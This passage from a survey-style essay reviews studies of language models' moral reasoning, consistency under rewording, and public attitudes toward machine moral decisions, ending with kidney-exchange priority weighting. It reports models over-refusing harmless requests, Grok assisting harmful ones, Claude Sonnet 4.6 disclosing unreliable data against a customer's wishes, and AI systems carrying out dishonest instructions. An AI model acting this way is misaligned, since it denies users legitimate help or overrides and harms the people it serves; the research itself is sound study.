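The team graded the working notes that 14 models wrote before giving their answers. On average, the models met 81 percent of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only 48 percent of those on weighing considerations. (These averages are calculated from the results listed for each model, and the paper's text gives slightly lower figures.) Claude models often analysed problems in a detached way and proposed a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps.

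Models that did well at mathematics or programming did not reliably do well here. In several model families, the smaller versions beat the largest. This may be because they write out more of their reasoning and so satisfy more criteria, in which case the score partly measures how much reasoning a model writes out.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University and co-author of the survey, thinks these results make models look worse than they are. The best models scored about 60 to 70 percent, but Lazar argues in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026) that nobody can interpret such a score without a human score for comparison. Chiu and colleagues' paper does contain a partial human baseline. To check the marking schemes, two groups of experts wrote careful responses of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas, arguing for opposite conclusions. The two groups averaged 53 and 55 percent,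 and the small difference suggests that the schemes don't favour either conclusion. The averages also suggest that a model scoring 60 to 70 percent may be doing no worse than an expert. The comparison is rough, since the experts wrote about only 30 cases and a longer response can satisfy more criteria.

Lazar and a colleague then gave models the experts' task of writing the marking schemes. The models' schemes scored as high as 89 percent when judged against the experts' schemes by *MoReBench*'s method. The experts' criteria were more often ambiguous than the models', and the models' scores on the original task rose when Lazar's team tidied up the experts' criteria. He concludes that reasoning about a single written case is "either solved or solvable" for language models. The evidence is strongest for recognising what matters in a case, because someone can write an excellent marking scheme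 without deciding what to do.

A written case also leaves out much of the work of moral judgment, because its writer has already picked out the morally relevant facts and summarized them in a few sentences. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 percent of the task for the model and then grading it on the rest. An official interviewing a claimant, by contrast, has to notice for herself that he is confused and may not understand the form. Of the 69 papers in the survey, only one made models find the relevant details in a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information.

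Lazar's laboratory has since tested part of this problem by adding irrelevant details and chat transcripts to 1,000 written cases. The models still picked out the morally relevant features. Lazar acknowledges that the test may have been too easy.

### Recognising reasons and acting on them

Lazar uses the term "normative competence" for the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. He calls recognising and understanding reasons the analytical part, and being disposed to act on them the practical part. A person may have one without the other, for example by knowing what he ought to do but not doing it, or by doing the right thing out of kindness without being able to explain why.

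Lazar believes that today's models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. His evidence includes blind ratings like those in the moral Turing test and a 2025 experiment in which his own team compared models with people. Evaluators rated the models' analyses at least as highly as the people's, but the experiment covered only twelve cases. His claim concerns only analysis, and none of this evidence shows that a model would behave well if it had to act. His baseline is also the median person, and a hospital ethics committee or an experienced judge may reason much better than that.

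A study from Lazar's laboratory illustrates the difference. Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali tested whether models would help people get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules when helping would harm nobody. They also included requests that a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate. xAI's Grok often helped with both, including obviously harmful requests. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were better at distinguishing the two kinds, although every model was somewhat too reluctant to help people get around bad rules.

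Lazar thinks this comes from training, not from a limit on what models can understand. Companies train models to obey the rules that apply to them, and the models then also favour making users obey rules of any kind. The pattern resembles GPT-5's strict application of the law in the court experiments. In a benefits office, such a model might enforce an absurd deadline that a sensible official would ignore.

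But officials who ignore rules may do so for people they like, and someone has to judge which rules deserve to be ignored. In this experiment, Lazar and his colleagues made that judgment, so their strongest evidence is the comparison between models. Claude and Gemini adjusted their refusals to the kind of request much more than the GPT models did, so language models don't have to treat every rule alike.

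### Whether wording changes the verdict

Researchers can test a model's consistency without knowing the right answer, just as they can measure noise among officials. If two descriptions of a case differ only in ways that don't matter morally, the verdict should be the same.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning that they more often favoured doing nothing. This was true in their first study, with 285 Americans and 22 dilemmas, and in a second with 490 people. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", which people did not. Such a model might answer "no" when asked whether a nurse should report a colleague's mistake and "no" again when asked whether she should keep quiet about it, and so recommend both options.

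An October 2026 test by Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, uses a larger set of 218 paired scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering in the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction. In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver stops him. A model that recommends doing nothing in both versions leaves the deer to suffer in one and has it killed in the other. The table gives results for four of the eight models:

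| Model | Do nothing in both versions | Intervene in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, small | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, large | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

In all three model families where the researchers could compare sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least, but it often made the opposite mistake. Asking models to state a moral principle before answering reduced the bias on average, but asking them to answer, argue against their answer and then answer again increased it.

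These figures probably overstate how often the problem would arise in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which a model reached opposing verdicts when told to reason from different moral theories. On average, the eight models chose to do nothing in both versions for 30 percent of the selected scenarios and 17 percent of a random sample of the full pool. Doing nothing twice can also be defensible, for instance if the driver thinks the decision is not hers to make. But an office that used such a model could get the result it wanted by choosing the default. It could ask whether to stop a payment or whether to continue it, and the model might answer "no" to either.

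*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, September 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in scenarios where they had to act instead of giving an opinion. In one scenario, the model monitors an industrial site where chemicals are leaking. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the leak, but its instructions say to wait for approval. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario with the same facts and numbers in different words, and ran each version 100 times at five levels of seriousness.

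Eight of the nine models had at least one scenario in which rewording alone changed how often they acted by more than 50 percentage points. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which acted in nearly every run under one wording and almost none under another. These figures are from each model's worst scenario. The models responded more sensibly to the stakes. In a scenario about selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the sale in 96 percent of runs when the upgrade cost almost nothing and in 2 percent when it cost half her monthly pension.

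The researchers also measured decisiveness. If *p* is the share of runs in which a model acts at a given level of seriousness, the score at that level is:

*decisiveness = 1 − 4 × p × (1 − p)*

A model scores 1 if it always or never acts, 0.64 if it acts in 90 percent of runs, and 0 if it acts in half of them. In a scenario about telling a bank customer how the bank uses personal data, six of the nine models averaged below 0.2. Because *p* combines all five wordings, a low score could mean that a model answers at random, or that it answers consistently within each wording but differently between wordings. Either way, a customer's treatment would depend on something irrelevant.

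Other tests found smaller effects. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) used 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits changed the models' verdicts 7.5 percent of the time, about as often as repeating the same question did. Retelling the events from a different point of view changed 24 percent of verdicts. These changes may not always be errors, since a reader might reasonably be more suspicious of someone telling his own side of a story.

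*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no reliable change in four models' answers after researchers reworded 262 questions. One question asked whether to protect an unframed watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. The result is an average over all the questions, so opposite changes could have cancelled out. Wording may also matter less in simple choices like the one above than in a long scenario with conflicting instructions.

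Neither Lee's team nor Libert's gave their scenarios to people, so their results alone can't show that models are less consistent than human officials, who also vary a great deal. Cheung and colleagues did compare models with people, and the models did worse. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than any in these tests. These may do better, given how much the bias fell between small and large models.

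Consistency also does not guarantee good judgment. A model that always favoured the same group would pass a test of whether rewording a question changes its answer. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models and found that all of them had biases concerning protected attributes, a category that includes race and sex.

### From better ratings to better decisions

Readers may prefer a model's moral reasoning to a philosopher's because it is better written, so their preference doesn't by itself show that the model would make better decisions. Hiding the source stops readers from marking an answer down because a machine wrote it, but they can still favor fluent writing. A fairer test would have an editor put both answers into the same style at the same length. If readers still preferred the model's answer, its reasons would be a more likely explanation.

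Flattery matters more when people ask about themselves. It can't easily explain GPT-4o's ratings against Appiah, because the raters had not written to the column about their own lives. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training a model to give the same moral verdict however the question was ordered. The model became more consistent and much more direct, with indirect answers falling from about 26 to 6 percent on one test. But it also accepted the user's framing of a problem more often, and its tendency to side with whoever was asking stayed at about 45 percent. Someone who asks such a model about a quarrel may get a clear, confident answer that would have been different if the other person had asked.

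Shared training data can make a model's judgments look better supported than they are. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns in their training text. Different companies train on much of the same text, so agreement between five models is weaker evidence than agreement between five people who reached their views separately. Similarly, Chiu and colleagues used a language model to decide which criteria each response satisfied, and although it agreed fairly well with human graders, it could miss the same things as the models it graded. Nearly all the papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey also used fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have seen in training.

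Snoswell and colleagues argue that language models understand morality much better than they act on it. A current model may write an excellent essay on privacy but still handle a customer's data badly. The researchers see this gap partly as an opportunity, since developers could use a model's understanding to train its behaviour.

In Libert and colleagues' bank scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the most consistent models, because it almost always told the customer what the internal documents said about personal data. It did so even after the bank's lawyers warned it that the documents contained errors and the customer asked to read the policy online instead. Readers would probably have given an essay in favour of openness high marks, but here the model was giving a customer unreliable information he no longer wanted.

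People can also fail to act on their own good advice, so a fair comparison would look at what both people and models do. It would also have to check whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its verdict. None of the 69 papers in the survey did this.

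## How people judge the same choice made by a person and by a machine

People may judge a person and a machine differently even when both do the same thing. Psychologists test this with vignettes, which are short stories about a decision, and change only whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Most of these experiments measure social acceptance, though they also give some clues about what people could reasonably accept.

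### Who should decide

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), by the psychologists Bigman and Gray, reports nine studies with people in the United States and Canada. In the first six, some participants read about a person making a life-changing decision, and others read about a computer making it. They rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for that person or computer to make the decision. The table shows average ratings from five of these studies.

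| Decision | Outcome in the story | Person | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | None given | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Whether to release prisoners on parole | None given | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Whether to fire a missile at a terrorist | The terrorist survives and four children die | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Whether to perform risky surgery on a child | The child dies | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Whether to perform risky surgery on a child | The child recovers | 3.4 | 2.7 |

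In the surgery story, a car has hit a boy, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5 percent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. A doctor whose patient died got a slightly higher rating than a computer whose patient recovered. This comparison is rough, because the two ratings come from separate studies and the story in which the boy died also included praise for the doctor's compassion.

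Another study used the missile story to compare good and bad outcomes. A successful strike raised the ratings overall, but the gap between the officer and the computer did not change significantly, so expecting the computer to get things wrong isn't the only reason people object. In some of the stories, Bigman and Gray told participants that the computer had no compassion. This might have produced the result, but the gap was nearly as large when they removed that line.

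Their explanation is that people think machines lack a complete mind. They asked participants how well each decider could think and plan, and how much it could feel things such as fear or guilt. In the parole study, participants rated the computer 2.7 out of 5 for thinking and 1.2 for feeling, and rated a human committee 3.9 and 3.7. Taking these ratings into account removed about 60 percent of the gap in approval. In four of the five later studies that repeated this analysis, no significant gap remained.

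This kind of analysis shows that people who see less of a mind in the computer also approve of it less, but not which causes the other. Someone who hates the idea of a computer on a parole board may deny that it can think for that very reason. Bigman and Gray tested the link more directly by giving the medical computer an expressive voice and having it claim emotions. Ratings of its feelings rose from 1.1 to 2.0 out of 5, but approval hardly changed. They suspect that people find a machine with feelings unnerving, which would cancel out any gain in approval. The increase may also have been too small to matter, since 2.0 is still low.

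Two other changes did more to reduce the aversion. When 100 people could choose who should decide about the surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer alone. Evidence of the computer's skill also helped, but only when people compared it directly with the doctor. When both made successful decisions 75 percent of the time, 7 percent of people chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was still 75 percent, 72 percent chose the computer and 28 percent chose the doctor, whose decisions would go wrong five times as often.

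When people rated only one decision-maker, the computer's success rate made no significant difference to their ratings, even though they had read that doctors succeed 75 percent of the time on average. The computer with a 95 percent success rate scored 2.6, and the average doctor scored 2.9. A hospital that announces its system's success rate may therefore persuade few patients, unless it asks them to choose between the system and a doctor with a worse record.

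### Objections to maximising

Bigman and Gray did not test whether people dislike machines making decisions in general or moral decisions in particular. *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* (Dietvorst and Bartels, 2022) compared seven decisions by a health insurer. Some had little to do with morality, such as whom to send advertisements, and others had a lot to do with it, such as whether to pay for a prescribed medicine.

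In all seven cases, people thought an algorithm was more likely than an employee to maximise, that is, to choose whatever scored best on some measurable outcome and ignore everything else. Another group rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to leave the insurer if it gave the decision to an algorithm. The average was 1.8 for advertisements and 3.4 for medicines. Across the seven decisions, people were more likely to leave when a decision involved their sense of right and wrong, and when they thought maximising was a bad way to make it.

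In two more studies, Dietvorst and Bartels asked people about decisions such as who gets the last table in a restaurant and whom a helicopter rescues from a flood. They told participants that a person and an algorithm would make these decisions equally accurately. Participants still preferred the person more strongly when they saw a decision as a moral one, and the decision's perceived importance did not fully explain this preference.

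The final study tested whether people object to the algorithm or to the maximising. About 1,600 people imagined that their insurer had a new way of deciding which medicines to cover. The table shows how likely they would be to leave the insurer, again on a scale from 1 to 5.

| New decision-maker | No mention of maximising | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

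Training the employee to maximise made people much more likely to leave. Training the algorithm made less difference, presumably because people expected it to maximise anyway. The gap between the employee and the algorithm fell from 0.81 to 0.42, so beliefs about maximising seem to account for about half of the gap. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that people expect even a trained employee to consider other things, such as moral rules. That could be a sensible reason to prefer the employee, who might notice when the training leads to an absurd result.

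These studies can't fully separate a dislike of consequentialism from a dislike of insurers. The maximising employee weighed "measurable costs and benefits", and many readers probably suspected that the costs were the company's. They may have objected to a firm putting money before patients rather than to a rule that does the most good for patients.

Research on moral advice largely avoids this problem, because an adviser has no profits to protect. Simon Myers and Jim Everett reported in 2025 that people distrusted advisers who gave utilitarian advice, whether human or AI. Many philosophers also doubt utilitarianism. Dietvorst and Bartels cite a survey of 73 ethics professors in which only 27 percent endorsed it.

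### When people want the machine to make the sacrifice

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015), people read about a runaway mine train with four miners aboard. If nobody acts, the train will crash and kill all four. A repairman or, in other versions, a robot can use a switch to divert the train onto a side track, where it will kill one other miner.

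People expected the robot, more than the repairman, to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more if it did nothing. Most thought it was permissible for the repairman to divert the train, but they blamed him more for doing so than for letting the four die. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, reports similar patterns of blame in Japan and the United States. But in an earlier experiment by Komatsu and others, described in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, people judged the wrongness of each choice the same way for a person and a robot.

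The result also depends on what kind of robot people have in mind. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz concluded from three further studies that readers usually imagine a mechanical one. When people see a picture of a more humanlike robot, they judge the robot more as they would judge a person.

César Hidalgo and colleagues offer an explanation in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021). They argue that people judge other people by their intentions and machines by their results. Readers can imagine why a repairman might be unable to bring himself to kill someone, and may partly excuse him for not acting. They don't extend that sympathy to a robot that does nothing, so they see only four deaths it could have prevented.

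### Fitting the findings together

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies asked different questions. Bigman and Gray asked whether a machine should be in charge of a decision, while Malle's team asked what a robot should do once it is in charge. One person could consistently hold both views. People wouldn't hire an untrained passenger to fly a plane, but they might blame him for a crash if the pilot collapsed and he refused to touch the controls.

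People expect machines to maximise, but their judgement also depends on the setting. In the mine, maximising means saving four lives instead of one, and nobody else is available to decide. At the insurer, an employee could decide instead, and the company chooses what to maximise. The same expectation can therefore lead people to demand that a robot in the mine sacrifice one person and to reject an algorithm at the insurer.

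Hidalgo's explanation does not account for every finding. If people judged machines purely by results, a successful missile strike should have improved the computer's ratings much more than the officer's, and it did not. But those participants were rating the computer's right to decide as well as what it did.

*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* argues that people are averse only to certain machine decisions. People accept a human nurse forcing medication on a patient but do not accept a machine doing so. They accept either one disobeying an order that would violate the patient's wishes. In another example, two drunk people cause an accident at sea that also endangers an innocent victim. People did not judge a human lifeguard harshly for saving either the pair or the victim. They judged a robot that saved the pair more harshly, even though it had saved more lives.

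People do not always want robots to save the greatest number. They may give humans more leeway to choose but expect a machine to follow the rule they themselves think is right. If so, this would fit both cases, with people thinking the right rule is to save the most lives in the mine and to put the innocent first at sea. This would be difficult for designers, because people who disagreed with the machine's rule would see it as failing, while they might forgive a lifeguard for making either choice.

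Consent also seems to matter. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), ran eight experiments with 5,837 people. In most of the stories, the patient was unconscious. Participants approved less of withdrawing life support when an AI doctor made the decision than when a human doctor did. The gap disappeared when the doctor kept the patient alive, and also when the doctor actively ended the life of a patient who had asked to die. The patient's request is a likely explanation for the last result, since it leaves the machine less to decide. The seriousness of the act can't explain it, because many people find active killing harder to accept than withdrawing treatment.

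People's judgements can also depend on whether they would be the ones at risk. In 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of other people, but did not want to ride in them. In Dietvorst and Bartels's summary, people want their own car to protect its passengers at all costs and other people's cars to serve the greater good.

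Suppose a car must either kill ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its only passenger. Someone behind a veil of ignorance, who didn't know which of the eleven people they would be, would have a 1 in 11 chance of dying if the car swerved and a 10 in 11 chance if it didn't. Almost everyone in that position would choose the car that swerves. But buyers know they will usually be the passenger, so they may prefer a car that protects them. If manufacturers sold what customers wanted, they might fill the roads with cars that most of those customers think are worse for society. Surveys could therefore get opposite results depending on whether people answer as citizens or as buyers.

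### What people do when they can hand over a choice

In most of these experiments, people judged somebody else's decision. They may behave differently when they face a hard decision themselves. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave people a real choice between two donations to children's charities. One would buy a mosquito net for one child, and the other would buy vitamin supplements for seven. Both protect young children from conditions that can kill them. The net was the default, so helping the seven required an active choice, as in the mine. The researchers paid out one donation in ten.

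Participants could make the choice themselves or hand it over, some to an AI and others to another participant. In the first experiment, with 800 people who were mostly students in Germany, 17 percent handed the choice to the AI and 7 percent to another participant. In a larger experiment with German and American samples resembling the general population, the figures were 28 and 18 percent.

This does not directly contradict Bigman and Gray, because the human alternative was different. Their participants compared a computer with a doctor, an officer or a committee of experts. In Hüholt and Szech's study, the only other person participants could choose was a stranger with no obvious advantage in judgment. Hüholt and Szech argue that expertise matters less in a dilemma with no right answer, but people may still trust an experienced doctor more than a stranger. In addition, most of Hüholt and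 Szech's participants in every group kept the decision for themselves.

The motives are harder to establish. In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who chose the AI said it would make a better decision, and 19 percent said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who chose a stranger instead, 4 percent gave the first reason and 44 percent the second. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that people chose the AI for its judgment and the stranger to avoid responsibility.

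Hüholt and Szech suspect people's belief in the AI's judgment is partly an excuse. In their second experiment, some people made the choice for real and others imagined it. Those who could use the AI rated its moral abilities at 2.8 out of 5 when the decision was real and 2.6 when it was imaginary. Those whose only alternative was a person rated AI at 2.5 in both cases. Nobody had learned anything new about the AI, so a wish to justify using it could explain the difference. But the effect is small, and thinking harder about a real decision might also have changed people's opinions.

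Other experiments involve more obvious self-interest. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave people $10 to divide between themselves and somebody else. They could involve ChatGPT in the decision if they spent extra time on the experiment. Many participants thought the AI could take on moral responsibility. These people delegated to it, acted more in their own interest and found this less morally troubling.

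In 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues found that people cheated more when they could hand the task to an AI. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, how much they cheated depended on how they instructed the machine. AI systems were also often more likely than human assistants to carry out fully dishonest instructions. The risk of cheating is greatest when both effects are present, because a person who would not cheat directly may find it easier to ask a machine to do it, and the machine may be less likely than a person to refuse.

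Willingness to delegate is therefore poor evidence that a machine's decision is acceptable. People who delegate a choice gain relief or money, while someone else usually bears the consequences. In Hüholt and Szech's experiment, nobody consulted the children affected. Hüholt and Szech also mention an earlier study of an imaginary layoff, in which the people affected preferred a human decision-maker.

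A lack of protest can also mislead. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies about employers that discriminated by gender when hiring, and found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. This fits Hidalgo's view that people look for bad intentions in humans, since an algorithm does not seem to hate anyone. But the rejected applicants lose just as much, and an employer could escape criticism by automating a practice that would cause a scandal if a manager carried it out.

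### Machines that check instead of deciding

If people dislike machines making decisions but readily hand difficult choices to machines, an organisation might let people decide and have a machine check that they follow the rules. For example, a hospital could leave ventilator decisions to its doctors and use a program to flag any case in which a patient seems to have lost priority because of a disability.

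*Algorithms as partners in crime* (2023) supports having a machine correct a person's decisions, mainly because of how people behave rather than what they approve of. In online experiments, people made similar decisions whether another person or a machine was there to correct them. When people had to correct the machine, they tended to take advantage of its bad decisions instead of fixing them. This is a problem for the common policy of having a person review a machine's decisions, at least when the reviewer benefits from the machine's mistakes.

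Evidence about attitudes to AI advisers is mixed. Most people in Bigman and Gray's study wanted a doctor to consult a computer. But Laakasuo and colleagues found that limiting the AI to a recommendation did not remove the gap in approval when the AI favoured withdrawing life support. People may like the idea of an AI adviser in general but still disapprove when a doctor follows its advice to let a patient die.

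A checker has a smaller role than an adviser because it only points out that a choice may break a rule, without recommending another. It might meet less resistance for that reason, but neither of these experiments tested that. Acceptance would probably also depend on whether doctors can override a warning by explaining why the case is an exception. If they can't, the program makes the final decision in every case it flags.

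### Whether attitudes are changing

Many of the older experiments took place before language models became common, so people's views may have changed. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat. It gave the mine train story to 1,002 American adults in August 2025, using four versions, and asked whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

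| Whom the questions were about | Permissible | Should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71% | 73% |
| A robot | 71% | 79% |
| A robot, with a mention that engineers had programmed it | 62% | 68% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 63% | 65% |

Unlike Malle's team, Chen and Xie found no significant difference between the repairman and the robot. This is only weak evidence that people now apply the same standards to both. The robot was still six points ahead on what should happen, and with about 250 people reading each version, the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 13 points. Chen and Xie also did not ask about blame, where the earlier experiments had found some of their clearest differences.

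Mentioning the engineers lowered approval by 5 to 13 points, depending on the comparison. The drop was clearest when people were asked what the robot should do, and less certain when the comparison was with the repairman. One explanation is that a repairman has seconds to react, while engineers can think for months and are planning to kill someone. But approval also fell when the questions were still about the robot and the story only mentioned who had programmed it.

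Every robot has designers, so the version that omits them gives readers less information about the same event. If acceptability requires good information, the lower figures may be the better guide to it. An organisation could also win approval by not mentioning its designers. For example, the liver scheme can be described as "the computer ranks the patients" or as "a committee chose the formula that ranks the patients", and people might react differently to the two descriptions.

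Other recent results show no clear trend. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine acted together, more blame for one meant less for the other. The experiments on life support, also published in 2025, found that the gap between human and AI doctors persists for some decisions. These studies used different stories and asked about different things, so they can't show whether attitudes have changed. To find out, researchers would need to ask similar groups of people the same questions every few years.

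### The limits of invented stories

Vignettes let researchers change one detail at a time, which is almost impossible with real decisions. But people answer them as spectators, and Hüholt and Szech's second experiment suggests that hypothetical answers can understate how differently people treat an AI and another person. When the donation was imaginary, 26 percent handed the choice to the AI and 21 percent to another person, a gap of 5 points. When it was real, the figures were 30 and 16 percent, a gap of 14 points.

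The answers a survey offers can also create a preference that people do not otherwise have. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, made this criticism of the Moral Machine, a large online survey that made people choose whom a self-driving car should kill. The results appeared to show that people wanted cars to spare women over men and the young over the old. Bigman and Gray used a different format in their own studies and concluded that the forced choice had produced this apparent preference for unequal treatment.

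Small changes in wording also affect these judgments. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports an experiment in which people held a human more responsible for bad results than for good ones. When the researchers removed words that described what the human or robot was thinking and made the question about responsibility clearer, people held both humans and robots more responsible for good results than for bad ones. Stories about machines often contain words such as "decides" or "wants", so researchers may partly be measuring reactions to their own descriptions.

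Vignettes usually supply facts that nobody has in real life, such as the exact chance that an operation will kill the patient. Real patients have to decide whether to believe the hospital's figures. People's reactions to reading a vignette once also can't show how they will feel about a system after using it for years, or after it has wrongly refused them something. They might come to accept it with use, or lose trust in it after one public failure.

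### Why the decider matters

Despite these limits, outcomes alone do not easily explain all the results. Social acceptance depends partly on who decides. In the surgery study, people found the doctor's role in choosing to operate more acceptable than the computer's, although the boy faced the same danger and made the same recovery in both cases.

Judging the same decision differently depending on who makes it is not necessarily irrational. Most people would accept a five-year prison sentence from a court but not five years of captivity imposed by the victim's family, even if the family had reached the correct figure. Whether a preference for a human decision-maker is equally reasonable depends on the reason for it. A claimant who objects that a program cannot notice unusual facts has a good reason if this is true, and the office using the program can test whether it is. Someone who objects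 that an insurer chose the program's goal to save money also has a good reason, though the same objection would apply to an employee with the same instructions. Unfamiliarity is a weaker reason because it may fade. Whether a decision-maker needs feelings is more contested, since philosophers disagree about what part emotion should play in moral judgment.

A consequentialist could reply that people's reactions are outcomes too. If patients distrust a computer, they may avoid the hospital and become sicker, so the hospital should count that harm. This is a reasonable way to include acceptance, but it treats the patients' objection only as a source of harm. The hospital could reduce that harm by having a doctor announce the computer's decisions as her own. Approval would probably rise and the same patients would get the same treatment, but patients would have accepted the decisions only because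 the hospital had misled them about who was making them.

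## Turning public moral opinion into decision rules

Instead of hiding the computer behind a doctor, a hospital could try to build the public's moral views into it. Researchers usually do this in five steps:

1. Choose the features of a case that may count, such as a patient's age.
2. Show people pairs of cases and ask which one they would favour.
3. Fit a statistical model that predicts their choices from the features.
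4. Combine many people's answers or models into one rule.
5. Apply the rule to new cases.

Basing decision rules on public opinion is attractive because nobody has to choose a moral theory first. Researchers ask people to compare pairs of cases because, as *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* points out, people are better at naming the features that matter than at reporting how much weight each should get. When its participants were asked which features should not affect who gets a kidney, the vast majority agreed on race, gender, religion and wealth, but they disagreed about criminal records and dependent children.

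### From choices to weights

A common choice for the third step is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a weight, *w*, and uses the weights to predict how often people will prefer option *i* to option *j*:

*probability that people prefer i to j = wᵢ ÷ (wᵢ + wⱼ)*

If one patient has a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 0.25, the model predicts that people will choose the first with probability 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8. Only the ratio matters, so weights of 4 and 1 would give the same result.

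A computer searches for the weights that make people's actual answers most likely. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three patients and 100 answers about each pair. People choose A over B 63 times, A over C 72 times and B over C 58 times. The best weights are 1 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C, which predict 64, 71 and 59. The fit is not perfect because the model has only two free numbers to fit three results.

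### A kidney exchange with public priorities

Freedman's team applied this method to kidney exchanges between patients with incompatible donors. When several plans tie for the most transplants, a standard program may pick one arbitrarily. The researchers wanted to use public opinion to break the ties.

The researchers first asked 100 people online to name four features that ought to affect who gets a kidney and four that ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something that should count and 10 times as something that should not. For behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, the figures were 53 and 5, and for general health they were 44 and 9. The researchers kept these three features and dropped the rest, including dependants (18 and 5). They admit that they had given age as an example in the instructions, which probably raised its count.

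They then gave each feature two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This made eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people judged every pair.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, no cancer | 94% | 1 |
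| 30, light drinker, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, no cancer | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

Age mattered most, but it did not always decide the ranking, since a healthy 70-year-old who drank little ranked above a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had cancer. Heavy drinking counted against patients more than cancer did, but that result depends on the levels of drinking and illness the researchers picked. The cancer was in remission, and an active cancer might have counted more than drinking.

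The modified program first calculates the largest possible number of transplants. Among the plans that reach this number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total weight. It never reduces the number of transplants to help a favoured patient, because nobody in the survey had said whether one young patient should come before two old ones.

Even so, the weights may not be suitable for adding up. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) object in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that the weights measure how often people prefer a patient, not how much good a transplant does. If 90 percent of people would choose a young patient over an old one, the young patient's weight is nine times the old patient's, but this does not make the young patient's life nine times as valuable.

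The difference can change a decision. Suppose one plan treats a patient from the top row of the table and one from the bottom row, while another treats two from the second row. The first plan wins by 1.003 to 0.472. Freedman and colleagues also tried weights that kept the same order but fell in tiny equal steps from 1 to 0.993. With those weights, the second plan wins by 1.998 to 1.993. In their simulations, however, switching between the two sets of weights barely changed which kinds of patient the program matched, while the order of the patients mattered much more.

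The simulations covered five years of daily matching. When the computer broke ties arbitrarily, it matched about 62 percent of each type of patient. When it used the public's priorities instead, the overall share stayed the same, but it matched patients from the top row nearly twice as often as those from the bottom row. Using public opinion only to break ties therefore moved many transplants from one group to another.

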